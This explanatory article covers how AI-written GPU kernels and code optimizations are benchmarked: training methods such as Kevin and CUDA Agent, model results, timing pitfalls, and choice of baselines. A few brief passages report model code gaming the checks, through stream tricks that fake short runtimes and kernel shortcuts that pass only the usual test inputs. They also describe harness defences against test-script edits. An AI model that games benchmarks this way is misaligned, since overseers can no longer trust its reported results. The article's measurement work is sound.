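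An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup. At first, the model made one attempt at a time, and its progress stalled after about 50 training steps. A kernel with a single syntax error scored 0, the same as one that was entirely wrong, so training did not favor kernels that were nearly correct.

Baronio and colleagues then trained a second version, Kevin, over four rounds with feedback. Each attempt earns its own score plus a share of the scores that follow, with the share shrinking by a factor of 0.4 per round. Suppose the first kernel fails to compile, the second works at half of PyTorch's speed and the third reaches 1.5x. If the sequence stopped there, their scores would be 0, 0.8 and 1.8, and the first attempt would earn

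0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4² × 1.8 = 0.61

This rewards a failed attempt that leads to a good kernel.

In the test, each model made 16 separate series of eight attempts at each task, producing 128 kernels. The average speedup below uses the fastest correct kernel for each task and counts an unsolved task as 0x. Dividing this average by the share of tasks solved gives the average for solved tasks alone.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average speedup | Average on solved tasks | Faster than PyTorch |
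|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 82% | 1.10x | 1.34x | 43% |
| Trained on single attempts | 82% | 0.85x | 1.04x | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 0.53x | 0.95x | 23% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 0.78x | 2.05x | 21% |

Kevin scored higher than o4-mini because it solved more than twice as many tasks. On the tasks o4-mini solved, its kernels were about twice as fast as PyTorch on average, though these may have been the tasks with the most room for speedup. Training Kevin over several rounds instead of on single attempts did not help it solve more tasks or beat PyTorch more often, but it raised the share of tasks with a speedup of at least 1.5x from 16% to 20%.

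The 1.10x figure also depends on picking the best of 16 series. A single series of eight attempts averaged 0.40x for Kevin and 0.08x for QwQ-32B.

### CUDA Agent

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University did similar training on a much larger scale. They started with Seed1.6, a ByteDance model with 230 billion parameters. Since 250 benchmark tasks are too few for such training, they collected PyTorch operations and had a language model chain up to five of them into new tasks. They kept only tasks whose outputs were repeatable and varied with the input, and which ran for 1 to 100 milliseconds in eager mode. They also removed tasks whose code closely resembled a KernelBench task, which left 6,000. The training and test tasks still use the same kinds of PyTorch operations, so the results measure how well the model handles new combinations of familiar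 operations.

The model works at a command line, where it profiles the PyTorch code, writes a kernel, compiles and tests it, and revises it until the kernel runs at least 5% faster than torch.compile. The model can take up to 150 steps per task in training and 200 in the final test. The harness blocks changes to the test scripts and stops the model from falling back on PyTorch's own functions.

Dai and colleagues did not use the speedup itself as the reward, because some tasks allow far larger speedups than others and would dominate the training. They used four fixed values instead:

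| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | −1 |
| Correct | 1 |
| Correct and more than 5% faster than eager mode | 2 |
| Correct and more than 5% faster than both eager mode and torch.compile | 3 |

The first training run collapsed after 17 steps. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of CUDA in the model's earlier training data, because the model gave many pieces of CUDA code tiny probabilities, so small rounding errors in these probabilities destabilized the updates. They therefore first trained the model on single attempts, then had it work through tasks in the agent loop and fine-tuned it on the successful runs. They also used the model's runs to train a second network, which estimates how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. After this preparation, training ran for 150 steps.

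According to the abstract, CUDA Agent beats torch.compile on 100%, 100% and 92% of tasks in Levels 1, 2 and 3, but the paper's detailed results give 97%, 100% and 90%, which agree with its overall figure of 96.8%. In the same loop but without CUDA Agent's training, Seed1.6 beat torch.compile on 27.2% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 66.4% and Gemini 3 Pro on 69.6%. CUDA Agent's geometric mean speedup over torch.compile was 2.11x, counting only correct kernels.

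Dai and colleagues also tested versions that each lacked one part of the method:

| Version | Faster than torch.compile | Speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.8% | 2.11x |
| Speedup itself as the reward | 60.4% | 1.25x |
| No training of the second network | 50.9% | 1.00x |
| No fine-tuning on successful runs | 49.8% | 1.05x |
| Training on single attempts only | 14.1% | 0.69x |

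The third and fourth rows come from training runs that later collapsed, so those models also had less training. The score in the last row is lower than the untrained Seed1.6's 27.2%, so training on single attempts seems to have made the model worse at working in the loop.

### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in May 2026 with the ordinary KernelBench prompt and no feedback. They kept the fastest correct kernel out of five attempts, ran everything on an H200, and made the test stricter by adding hidden inputs and turning on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline. Each cell below shows the share of tasks solved, followed by fast_1.

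| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 52% | 99% / 65% | 96% / 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% / 47% | 97% / 63% | 94% / 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% / 35% | 99% / 59% | 90% / 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75% / 34% | 96% / 59% | 92% / 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% / 34% | 97% / 55% | 78% / 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% / 35% | 95% / 53% | 92% / 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% / 36% | 95% / 49% | 88% / 30% |

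In early 2025, most kernels that models wrote were incorrect. Given five attempts, newer models write a correct kernel for nearly every task, but even GPT-5.5 beats PyTorch's speed on only about half of them.

Results for GPT-5.6 support the same conclusion. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tested it on the first 60 tasks of Level 1, using Triton and BF16 on an A100. They excluded four tasks on which the correctness check was meaningless. GPT-5.6 solved 91.1% of the other 56, and on 22 of them its kernel beat the fastest of three PyTorch baselines. The median speedup on those 22 was 1.24x and the largest was 3.06x. GPT-5.6 also solved seven of the eight convolutions, a type of task that DeepSeek V3 had failed to solve in 100 attempts. The study's open models, which had 14 or 32 billion parameters, solved none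 of the convolutions.

The programming language can matter too. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model, solved none of the tasks in CUDA but 10.7% of them in Triton. Most of its CUDA code failed to compile because of mistakes in the C++ code that connects a kernel to PyTorch.

Reported scores are much higher for systems that search for longer. *CUDA Agent* reports a fast_1 of 97% for Claude Opus 4.5 on Level 2 against eager mode, but 69% against torch.compile. *EGG* (2026), which describes another agent framework, reports 99% and an average speedup of 2.95x for the same model on the same level. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists average Level 2 speedups on A100s of 2.69x for a system called STARK, 2.82x for KernelSkill and 3.55x for CUDA-L1. However, Dai and colleagues point out that CUDA-L1 was tested on the tasks it had trained on.

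Scores on other chips can be far lower. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) trains a model to write kernels for Huawei's Ascend processors. The model solved 73%, 35% and 20% of the tasks in the three levels, and its kernels ran faster than eager mode on 23%, 7% and 0%.

Papers that share a set-up may still score it differently. *CliffCompaction* (2026) takes its CUDA tasks and agent instructions from Dai and colleagues, but it averages 10 timed runs instead of KernelBench's usual 100 and counts any speedup above 10x as 10x. In its Triton experiments, the error tolerance is five times that of its CUDA experiments, and the model may call PyTorch's own operations.

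## How much of a measured speedup is timing noise?

Timing errors of a few per cent are common and can account for all of a 1.03x speedup, though they can't explain a properly timed speedup of 13x. KernelBench counts a kernel as faster than PyTorch even if its speedup is only 1.01x, and about a third of GPT-5.4's AlgoTune speedups in SEDIMA were 1.10x or less.

Timing errors are either random noise or bias. Random noise differs from run to run, for example when the operating system briefly interrupts a program, and averaging more runs reduces it. Averaging does not reduce bias, which makes the same program look faster in every run, for example because the harness always times the baseline before the GPU has warmed up.

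### Timing one GPU kernel

GPU kernel launches are asynchronous, so the CPU puts a kernel in a queue and moves on before the GPU has finished, or even started. Reading the CPU's clock before and after the call therefore measures only how long the launch took. NVIDIA's *Best practices when benchmarking CUDA applications* gives an average of 2.70 microseconds for launching an empty kernel on one of its servers. KernelBench's enlarged ReLU task takes PyTorch 6,970 microseconds, so a harness that timed only the new kernel this way would report a speedup of about 2,600x.

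The harness therefore has to synchronize, meaning the CPU waits for the GPU to finish before reading the clock. It should also synchronize before the first reading, or unfinished earlier work will count towards the kernel's time. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, and the harness must wait for whichever ones the kernel uses. The Scaling Intelligence Lab has seen falsely short runtimes, accidental or deliberate, from code that computed on one stream while the harness timed another.

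Most harnesses time kernels with CUDA events instead of the CPU's clock. An event is a marker in the GPU's queue, and the GPU records the time when it reaches the marker. The harness places one event before the kernel and one after, and the difference between their recorded times is the time that passed on the GPU. This can still include part of the launch, because if the queue is empty, the GPU reaches the first event immediately and then sits idle until the kernel arrives.

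Launch time matters most for short kernels. *Four Counter-Intuitive Lessons from Deep-Diving GPU Kernel Dispatch Overhead* (2026) points out that 5 microseconds of launch work is not negligible for a kernel that runs for about 24 microseconds. When launch time counts towards both programs, as on KernelBench's original ReLU task, it pulls the speedup towards 1x. Launch times also fluctuate. NVIDIA's launch time of 2.70 microseconds had a standard deviation of 16%, partly because the CPU changes its clock speed. That is about 0.4 microseconds, or 3% of the ReLU task's original 13 microseconds.

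Besides using larger inputs, a harness can launch many runs back to back. In *ThunderKittens 2.0*, a paper on a toolkit for writing GPU kernels, Sul and Ré (2026) place one event before 100 launches and one after, then divide the elapsed time by 100. The CPU queues the next run while the GPU works on the current one, so the launch time is hidden as long as the kernel takes longer to run than to launch.

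For even shorter kernels, the harness can use a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of launches that the CPU submits as one job. AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* (2026) describes this for a benchmark in which AI agents rewrite kernels. On some tasks, the harness records a graph that repeats the kernel for about a millisecond, replays it 100 times and divides each measured time by the number of repeats in the graph. If the recording fails, it times single calls with events instead.

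The fallback can create a false speedup. If the harness timed the 24-microsecond kernel call by call as the baseline and got 29 microseconds, then timed an identical kernel in a graph and got 24, it would report a 1.21x speedup. The harness therefore stores the timing method with each result, and AMD advises users to treat a speedup from mixed methods as suspect.

Whether to count launch time depends on how people will use the kernel. If a program launches it once and waits for the answer, launch time is part of the real running time.

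### Warm-up

The first run of a program often includes work that later runs don't repeat. In a batched matrix multiplication timed in Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, the first call took 2,775.5 microseconds because it had to load cuBLAS, and the second took 22.4. Without a warm-up, the average of ten runs would be about 298 microseconds.

Suppose the new program makes exactly the same call and the harness times it after the baseline. cuBLAS is already in memory, so the new program averages 22.4 microseconds, and the harness reports a 13x speedup.

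Timing the new program second can also put it at a disadvantage. On the Wafer company blog, Arellano describes a harness that times a reference kernel, then compiles, loads and times the new one. Loading moved the process to a different CPU core. The new kernel took 23.64 microseconds without a warm-up and 18.45 after ten warm-up runs, and another 90 runs made no difference.

A few warm-up runs are enough to load code, but the chip needs longer to reach a steady temperature and power draw. Sul and Ré use 500 for this reason. Zhang and colleagues use three, which are also meant to stabilize the GPU's clock frequency. Three runs of a one-millisecond kernel take only three milliseconds, which is probably too short for the chip to heat up. Because kernel runtimes vary so much, a fixed warm-up time would be more consistent than a fixed number of runs.

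### Cache state

Warm-up runs also leave data in the GPU's shared cache, so the timed runs may read their inputs from there instead of from main memory. In a real neural network, other operations would usually have replaced that data. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in FP32 takes up 67 megabytes, which fits in the 128-megabyte cache of NVIDIA's B200.

Repeated runs on the same input can leave that input in the cache, and this effect does not always cancel out when the harness divides one runtime by the other. A baseline that writes large intermediate results pushes its input out of the cache and has to fetch it from main memory again on the next run. A fused kernel has no such intermediate results, so its input may stay in the cache. Repeated runs can therefore exaggerate the gain from fusion.

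*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark that scores kernels by how close they come to the hardware's limit, clears the cache before every timed run. It overwrites a 256-megabyte block of memory with zeros and copies the inputs to new addresses. Sul and Ré found that clearing the cache this way noticeably increases the measured time, even when the timing events are placed correctly. They instead rotate through several sets of inputs that together take up at least three times the size of the cache, so the other sets displace each one before it is used again. For a kernel with 67 megabytes of input on a B200, their formula gives six sets.

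### Clock speed, power and heat

GPUs and CPUs raise their clock speed when they are cool and lower it when they reach a power or temperature limit. If a harness runs all the baseline timings before all the new program's timings, the new program runs on a hotter chip, and all its timings may be slightly too long. This error is a bias because it will recur when the benchmark is repeated in the same order.

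The values in the input matrices can also affect measured speed. For weeks, Sul and Ré could not match the speeds that the timing tool in CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library for matrix multiplication, reported for the library's kernels. Those kernels always seemed to be 100 to 150 trillion operations per second faster. By default, the tool rounds the inputs to whole numbers, so fewer bits change inside the chip from one operation to the next. The chip then draws less power and is less likely to slow itself down. Sul and Ré now give every kernel bit-for-bit identical inputs. In their experience, a harness's design choices, from how it clears the cache to how it draws random inputs, can change a result by up to 10%.

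Lin and colleagues lock the B200's clock at 1,500 megahertz, which makes results easier to reproduce but can also change the speedup. If the chip would otherwise run faster, locking slows arithmetic but not main memory, so compute-bound programs slow down more than memory-bound ones. Locking can also hide a real advantage of kernels that draw less power, since the chip could otherwise have run them at a higher clock speed. Sul and Ré instead leave the GPU idle for half a second between kernels.

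The protocols differ considerably:

| Protocol | Warm-up runs | Timed runs | Cache and clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench-Verified | 3 | 10 | Warm-up fills the cache |
| SOL-ExecBench | 10 | 3 trials of 50 | Cleared before each run, clock locked |
| ThunderKittens 2.0 | 500 | 100, back to back | Rotating inputs, pause between kernels |
| AgentKernelArena, graph method | 10 | 100 graph replays | No special steps described |
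| AgentKernelArena, event method | 10 | 100, back to back | No special steps described |

KernelBench uses 3 warm-up runs and 100 timed runs. Two careful protocols can still give different speedups for the same kernel, particularly if the kernel runs briefly or its inputs fit in the cache.

### Minimum, median or mean

All the protocols in the table report a mean, but a harness could also use the median or minimum. If nine runs take 1.00 milliseconds and a tenth takes 2.00, the mean is 1.10 milliseconds, while the median and minimum are both 1.00.

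The right choice depends on why the tenth run was slow. If another process interrupted it, the program takes 1.00 milliseconds, and the mean overstates its runtime by 10%. If the program reorganizes its memory on every tenth call, a job that calls it a million times will average 1.10 milliseconds per call, and only the mean shows this.

The minimum of repeated timings suits short CPU programs that do exactly the same work each time, because most disturbances add time and very few reduce it. It's a poor choice when the clock speed varies, as on a GPU whose clock isn't locked, because it selects the run when the chip was fastest. It also tends to fall as the number of runs rises, so the harness must run both programs the same number of times. The median is a good default for a noisy machine because a few interrupted runs barely affect it. The mean is best when total running time matters most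 and the machine is otherwise quiet.

A harness that places only two timing events around 100 runs records only their total time. That total gives the mean, but not the median, the minimum or how much the individual runs varied.

### An interval for the speedup

A speedup has two sources of random noise, the baseline's runtime and the new program's. For each program, the relative error of its mean runtime is

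e = standard deviation / (mean × √number of runs)

If both errors are small and independent, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the speedup is

speedup × (1 ± 2 × √(e₁² + e₂²))

where e₁ belongs to the baseline and e₂ to the new program. With ten runs each, the factor 2 should be about 2.1.

If a baseline averages 1.00 milliseconds and a new program averages 0.95, both with a standard deviation of 0.03, the measured speedup is 1.05x. With ten runs each, the standard errors of the two means are 0.95% and 1.00%, and the 95% confidence interval for the speedup is 1.02x to 1.08x. With 100 runs each, the interval narrows to 1.04x to 1.06x.

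The original KernelBench experiments ran each program 100 times, and the standard deviation of the runtimes was below 3% of the mean. If it was close to 3% for both programs being compared, the 95% confidence interval for the speedup extends about 0.85% either way, so a measured speedup of 1.01x is just distinguishable from 1x. With the same spread and ten runs per program, the interval extends 2.8% either way, and 1.01x can't be distinguished from 1x.

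For medians, the harness can use a bootstrap. For each program, it draws a random sample from the measured runtimes, allowing repeats, and then it computes the ratio of the two medians. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the ratios form the 95% confidence interval.

These calculations don't account for bias, and they assume that the runs are independent. Consecutive runs share the same temperature and clock speed, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 runs spread over a day, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

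### Memory layout on CPUs

Changing a setting that a CPU program never uses can bias its measured runtime, independently of heat or warm-up. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues timed a short C program that only adds to three counters in a loop. Between timings, they changed the length of an environment variable, a text setting that the operating system passes to every program. The program never used this variable, but its runtime often changed by about 33%, and once by almost 300%.

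The operating system loads these settings into memory before the stack, where functions keep their local variables. A longer setting moves the stack to different addresses, some of which the processor handles faster than others. Mytkowicz and colleagues averaged five runs for each length and got nearly the same result when they repeated the measurement, so they call the effect bias.

They then tested how this affects a speedup by comparing runtimes at two optimization levels of the compiler gcc, O2 and the higher O3, on 12 C programs from a standard benchmark suite. On `lbm`, the speedup from O3 ranged from 0.88x to 1.09x, depending only on the size of the environment. On `perlbench`, it ranged from 0.92x to 1.10x when they changed the link order, which is the order in which the build process joins the compiled files. Researchers with different user names or build scripts could reach opposite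 conclusions about O3, each with a tight confidence interval.

On an Intel Core 2 processor, the median difference between a program's best and worst speedup was 0.02 when link order changed and 0.01 when environment size changed. On an older Pentium 4, the differences were 0.08 and 0.04. Even the average speedup over the whole suite varied by 7% across 66 set-ups.

Mytkowicz and colleagues confirmed the cause by forcing the stack to start at the same address every time. The effect of environment size then disappeared on every program except `perlbench`, which copies the environment variables into another part of its memory. Link order matters partly because it moves the program's instructions in memory. In their processor simulation, one program ran faster when an important loop fitted into a single cache line.

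They remedy this by varying the set-up on purpose. For `perlbench`, they combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes and ran each of the 484 combinations three times. Across all the runs, O3 gave a speedup of 1.007 ± 0.003, so it does help this program, but by less than 1%.

Curtsinger and Berger (2013) point out in *STABILIZER* that a compiled program is only one sample from its possible memory layouts, no matter how many times it runs. Any edit to the code also changes the layout, so a comparison between old and new code mixes the effect of the edit with the chance effect of the new layout. In their tests, changing the link order alone made a program up to 57% slower.

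Their tool places a program's functions, stack and newly allocated data at random addresses, then moves the functions and stack again every half second. Each run thus averages over many layouts, and runtimes nearly always follow a normal distribution, which standard statistical tests require. The tool slows programs by a median of 6.7%, but it slows both versions being compared. Curtsinger and Berger used it to compare optimization levels in another compiler, LLVM, on 18 programs. O3 differed significantly from O2 on nine of them, but three of the nine became slower. Over the whole suite, the p-value was 0.264, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time.

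These experiments used compiled programs on processors more than a decade old, so the exact percentages may not carry over to AlgoTune, where Python programs call compiled libraries. Still, the results are a reason to distrust very small gains on CPU tasks, such as SEDIMA's 1.01x to 1.04x on matrix multiplication. Timing each problem instance ten times doesn't help if the memory layout is the same every time.

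Restarting the program between timings is an easy partial remedy. Many Linux systems place the stack at a random address each time a program starts, a security feature that Mytkowicz and colleagues had to switch off for their experiments. Suppose that runtimes vary by 3% within a process and that the average shifts by 1% from one process to the next. With 100 runs in a single process, the error is about 1.04%. Splitting the same 100 runs evenly across ten processes reduces it to 0.44%. For the confidence interval, each process then counts as one measurement.

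### Picking the fastest of many

Search systems time many candidate programs and keep the fastest, so random timing noise biases the measured speedup upward. Suppose a model writes 100 programs that are all exactly as fast as the baseline, and the harness times each one once, with a standard deviation of 2%. If the noise is normally distributed, the shortest of the 100 timings will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, or 5% too short. The search then reports a speedup of about 1.05x, even though the program it picked is no faster than the baseline.

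The table shows the expected false speedup for different numbers of candidates, assuming that the harness knows the baseline's runtime exactly:

| Candidates | One timing each | Mean of 10 timings | Mean of 100 timings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.024x | 1.007x | 1.002x |
| 10 | 1.032x | 1.010x | 1.003x |
| 100 | 1.053x | 1.016x | 1.005x |
| 300 | 1.061x | 1.019x | 1.006x |
| 1,000 | 1.069x | 1.021x | 1.007x |

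The effect shrinks quickly with more timings per candidate and grows slowly with more candidates. With 100 independent timings per candidate, it is too small to matter for most purposes.

Averaging doesn't remove the effect of differences in memory layout. If each candidate has its own layout and these layouts change runtimes by 2%, the search will favour candidates with layouts that happen to be faster. The best of 100 will again look about 5% faster, however many times the harness runs each candidate.

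Timing noise especially affects scores with a sharp threshold. Suppose a kernel passes the whole task to the same cuBLAS routine that PyTorch uses, so both take equally long. With one attempt, the kernel has a 50% chance of appearing faster and counting towards fast_1. With five such kernels, the chance that at least one appears faster is five in six, because PyTorch has only a one-in-six chance of recording the shortest time. Zhang and colleagues keep the fastest correct kernel out of five, so some of the smallest speedups in their results may be timing noise. Dai and colleagues avoid most of this problem in their training rewards by requiring a kernel to be more than 5% faster than the baseline.

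Timing noise can also inflate METR's score, because any task that measures below 1x is counted as 1x, which limits how far slow timings can lower the score. With up to 300 attempts per task, noise could add a few per cent, far too little to explain METR's 1.81x.

Running many statistical tests also makes it likely that some will find an effect that isn't there. Curtsinger and Berger ran 36 tests, each with a 5% risk of such a false positive, so they expected about 1.8 of them. This is why they also tested all the programs together.

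To get an unbiased speedup, the harness should time the winning program again and discard the timing that selected it. The new timing is also noisy, but the noise is as likely to make the program look slower as faster. A search that scores its final programs in a separate test, as SEDIMA does with its private test cases, also avoids the bias if it times them again there. For CPU programs, the harness should also restart or rebuild the program between timings, because otherwise the winner may keep a memory layout that happened to make it fast.

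The harness should also time the baseline again, alternating between the two programs. Suppose a chip heats up and slows down steadily by 2% over 20 runs. If the harness runs the baseline ten times and then the new program ten times, the new program looks about 1% slower than it is. Alternating between them reduces the error to about 0.1%, and reversing the order in every second pair removes it. The reported speedup should come from this second measurement, even if it is lower than the speedup that got the program selected in the search.

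## What should the new code be compared with?

However carefully a harness times two programs, the speedup still depends on which program supplies the baseline runtime. The baseline can be the code that came with the task, the same code with sensible settings, a version by a human expert, or the shortest runtime that the hardware allows. Suppose a new program takes 3 milliseconds, and the other runtimes are these made-up ones:

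| Compared with | Runtime (ms) | Speedup of the new program |
|---|---|---|
| Code as supplied | 12 | 4x |
| Same code, well configured | 4 | 1.33x |
| Human expert's version | 2.5 | 0.83x |
| Hardware limit | 2 | 0.67x |

All four speedups are correct. The 4x shows only that the supplied code was slow enough to improve. A competent user would have configured that code properly anyway, so they gain 1.33x from the new program. The 0.83x means a specialist still writes faster code, and the 0.67x means the new program could be made at most 1.5 times as fast.

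### The code as supplied

A speedup over the supplied code is the product of two ratios:

speedup = (supplied runtime / shortest possible runtime) × (shortest possible runtime / new runtime)

The first ratio, the slack, is how many times longer than necessary the supplied code runs. In the example, the slack is 6 and the second ratio is 0.67, so the speedup is 4x. The new program affects only the second ratio. The slack depends on the code that the benchmark's designers chose, and it is the highest speedup possible. A matrix multiplication in plain Python loops has a slack of more than 30,000, while a call to a tuned BLAS library has a slack close to 1.

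Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports results on speeding up code that trains an AI model, a task with a lot of slack. Within a year, the speedup from Anthropic's models rose from about 3x to about 52x. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. If all the models started from the same code on the same hardware, the slack cancels out when we compare them, and the latest program runs about 17 times as fast as the one from a year earlier.

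The 52x speedup means that the starting code took at least 52 times as long as necessary. If experts had already tuned that code to within a factor of two of the hardware limit, no model could have exceeded 2x. The 4x is what one person achieves in a working day or less, and more time would probably bring further gains. So the figures don't show that the model is 13 times better than an expert at optimization.

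Reference implementations are often slower than they could be, for good reason. Lin and colleagues explain that the PyTorch references in SOL-ExecBench, their NVIDIA benchmark, are meant to be readable and portable. These references define what the new program must compute, while other, faster programs serve as baselines.

### The same code, well configured

In KernelBench, the reference implementation is also the baseline, and it runs with PyTorch's default settings, which leave TF32 off for matrix products. Since an A100 can multiply matrices up to eight times as fast in TF32, a kernel that only switches it on could score nearly 8x. If the baseline also used TF32, the same kernel would score about 1x, and an excellent FP32 kernel would score about 0.13x.

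Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Stanford, published KernelBench-Verified in July 2026 to measure how much of the reported gain disappears in a fairer comparison. They switched on TF32 in the baseline and added hidden tests that rerun each kernel on rescaled and negated inputs. The seven models had five attempts per task, without feedback.

Their main score is the geometric mean speedup over the tasks that a model solved. Under the original test, GPT-5.5 scored 1.43x. With both changes, it scored 0.88x, and no model reached 1x at any level:

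| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90x | 0.85x | 0.92x | 0.88x |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84x | 0.73x | 0.86x | 0.80x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58x | 0.57x | 0.77x | 0.61x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53x | 0.62x | 0.63x | 0.60x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46x | 0.60x | 0.80x | 0.57x |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.28x | 0.65x | 0.76x | 0.48x |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32x | 0.62x | 0.59x | 0.47x |

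GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of all tasks, but the slowdowns from its other kernels outweighed those gains. A developer would discard the slow kernels and keep PyTorch for those tasks. METR's scoring method accounts for this by counting any task without a faster kernel as 1x, and GPT-5.5 would score above 1x by that rule. The 0.88x figure is the result of using every correct kernel, including those that slow the program down.

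To separate the effects of TF32 and the hidden tests, Zhang and colleagues also applied each change alone. These are GPT-5.5's results:

| Test | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.37x | 1.67x |
| One change | 1.17x (hidden tests) | 0.88x (TF32) |
| Both changes | 0.90x | 0.85x |

On Level 2, TF32 lowered the score by 47%, and the hidden tests lowered it by only another 3%. Many of these tasks contain a large matrix product, which TF32 makes much faster in the baseline. On Level 1, the hidden tests lowered the score by 15%, and TF32 lowered it by a further 23%. Level 1 includes many operations without a matrix product, such as ReLU. TF32 makes no difference to these, but a kernel for them can easily contain a shortcut that works only on the usual inputs.

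Neither change had much effect on most tasks. On 59 of the 250 tasks, switching on TF32 at least halved the speedup of at least one model. On 35 tasks, at least one model's kernel passed the original check but failed the hidden tests. Six tasks belong to both groups, and 162 belong to neither.

### What the TF32 comparison leaves open

The new baseline is less precise than the old one because TF32 rounds more coarsely. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss negligible for running neural networks, and many users switch TF32 on. But the models received a prompt written for the older test, and a kernel that kept full FP32 precision now looks slow by comparison.

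One of their examples suggests that this matters. On a Level 2 task that follows a matrix multiplication with four lighter operations, GPT-5.5 fused the lighter operations and left the multiplication to cuBLAS, scoring 0.21x against the TF32 baseline. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to fusion saving too little time next to the multiplication, but that should give a speedup of about 1x, and this program took nearly five times as long as the baseline. More likely, it ran the multiplication in ordinary FP32 while the baseline used TF32. If so, one extra line of code would have removed most of the difference.

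Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline penalizes models whose code calls cuBLAS, and they consider this a deliberate part of a realistic test. Still, part of the drop from 1.43x to 0.88x may reflect which number format a model chose rather than how well it wrote the rest of the kernel. In BF16, which uses the Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63x on Level 2.

The baseline is also not the strongest available. It runs in eager mode, although torch.compile could fuse many of the operations automatically. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for this choice:

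- torch.compile fails on some programs.
- The original KernelBench test uses eager mode, and they wanted to correct that test, not replace it.
- Beating eager PyTorch and beating a compiler are separate questions.

They expect that torch.compile would widen the gap on Levels 2 and 3, so their comparison favors the models in this respect. They also caution that their results may not carry over to training or to other chips, because they tested only inference on a single H200.

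The study's most important limit is that the models could not revise their kernels, so it doesn't refute results such as CUDA Agent's 2.11x speedup over torch.compile. CUDA Agent was trained to write kernels and revises them with feedback. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that feedback improves both correctness and speed. Number formats still matter for such systems, however. torch.compile doesn't turn on TF32 by itself, so an agent that does gains an advantage unless the harness also turns it on for the baseline. Timing CUDA Agent's kernels against torch.compile with TF32 on would show how much of the 2.11x depends on this.

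### Speed bought with memory

A program can also run faster because it uses more memory, for example by storing a rearranged copy of its data. KernelBench does not account for the extra memory. Zhang and colleagues recorded each program's peak memory, the largest amount of GPU memory it had allocated at any moment. If a kernel doubles the speed but triples the peak memory, a large network may no longer fit on the GPU.

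| Peak memory | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, average relative to PyTorch | 81% | 88% | 114% |
| GPT-5.5, share of tasks with a saving | 82% | 64% | 36% |
| All seven models, share of tasks with a saving | 61–83% | 56–64% | 20–36% |

Overall, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels raised peak memory. Memory savings were common on Level 1, where fusing a few steps removes the need to store intermediate results. GPT-5.5's GELU kernel ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch and used 48% as much memory. On the complete networks of Level 3, most kernels did not save memory.

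Using less memory didn't always make a program faster, and neither did using more. Many kernels saved memory on compute-bound tasks but were still slower than PyTorch. On a three-layer network, Gemini 3 Flash stored its weight matrices in transposed form to avoid transposing them during the run. This saved no time, because cuBLAS already handles transposed matrices with almost no overhead. The program used 1.81 times as much memory as PyTorch and ran at 0.26 times the speed.

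Peak memory measures how much space a program reserves, not how many bytes it moves. The roofline model depends on the bytes moved, and measuring those requires a hardware profiler.

### A human expert's version

A configured baseline still contains whatever slack the original programmer left in the code. Comparing the new program with an expert's optimized version removes that slack from the result. If the expert and the model both start from the same code, the ratio of their speedups is simply the ratio of their runtimes:

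(old runtime / model's runtime) / (old runtime / expert's runtime) = expert's runtime / model's runtime

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues at UC Berkeley, 2025) applies this idea in a benchmark of 102 tasks from ten open-source projects, including NumPy, Pillow (an image library) and llama.cpp (which runs language models). To find the tasks, the team had a language model search each project's history for changes that looked like performance improvements and write tests for them. They then ran the tests on the code from before and after each change, kept the changes that greatly improved performance, and reviewed those by hand.

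The model receives the project as it was before the expert's change, along with one performance test, and has up to three hours to speed it up as an agent that can edit files and run commands. Epoch AI's *GSO* page reproduces the prompt, which includes a warning against optimizing only for that test's inputs. A solution succeeds if it passes the correctness checks and reaches at least 95% of the speed of the expert's code, averaged over several performance tests with a harmonic mean. For example, if the expert cut a runtime from 10 seconds to 2, the model must reach about 2.1 seconds. A solution that takes 3 seconds fails, even though it runs 3.3 times as fast as the original code.

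One task is to count the images in a TIFF file, which can store several. Pillow's old code loaded them one after another. Each image's entry in the file gives the address of the next. Shetty and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini followed these addresses without decoding any image. The number of steps now grows in proportion to the number of images rather than to its square, and the program ran about 4.2 times as fast.

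On another task, the experts rewrote a slow NumPy function in C++. o4-mini instead added a Python function that handled one simple case, which did not address the slow C code underneath. About 60% of the tasks require changes to code in languages other than Python. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini solved 21% of the pure Python tasks but only 4% of the others.

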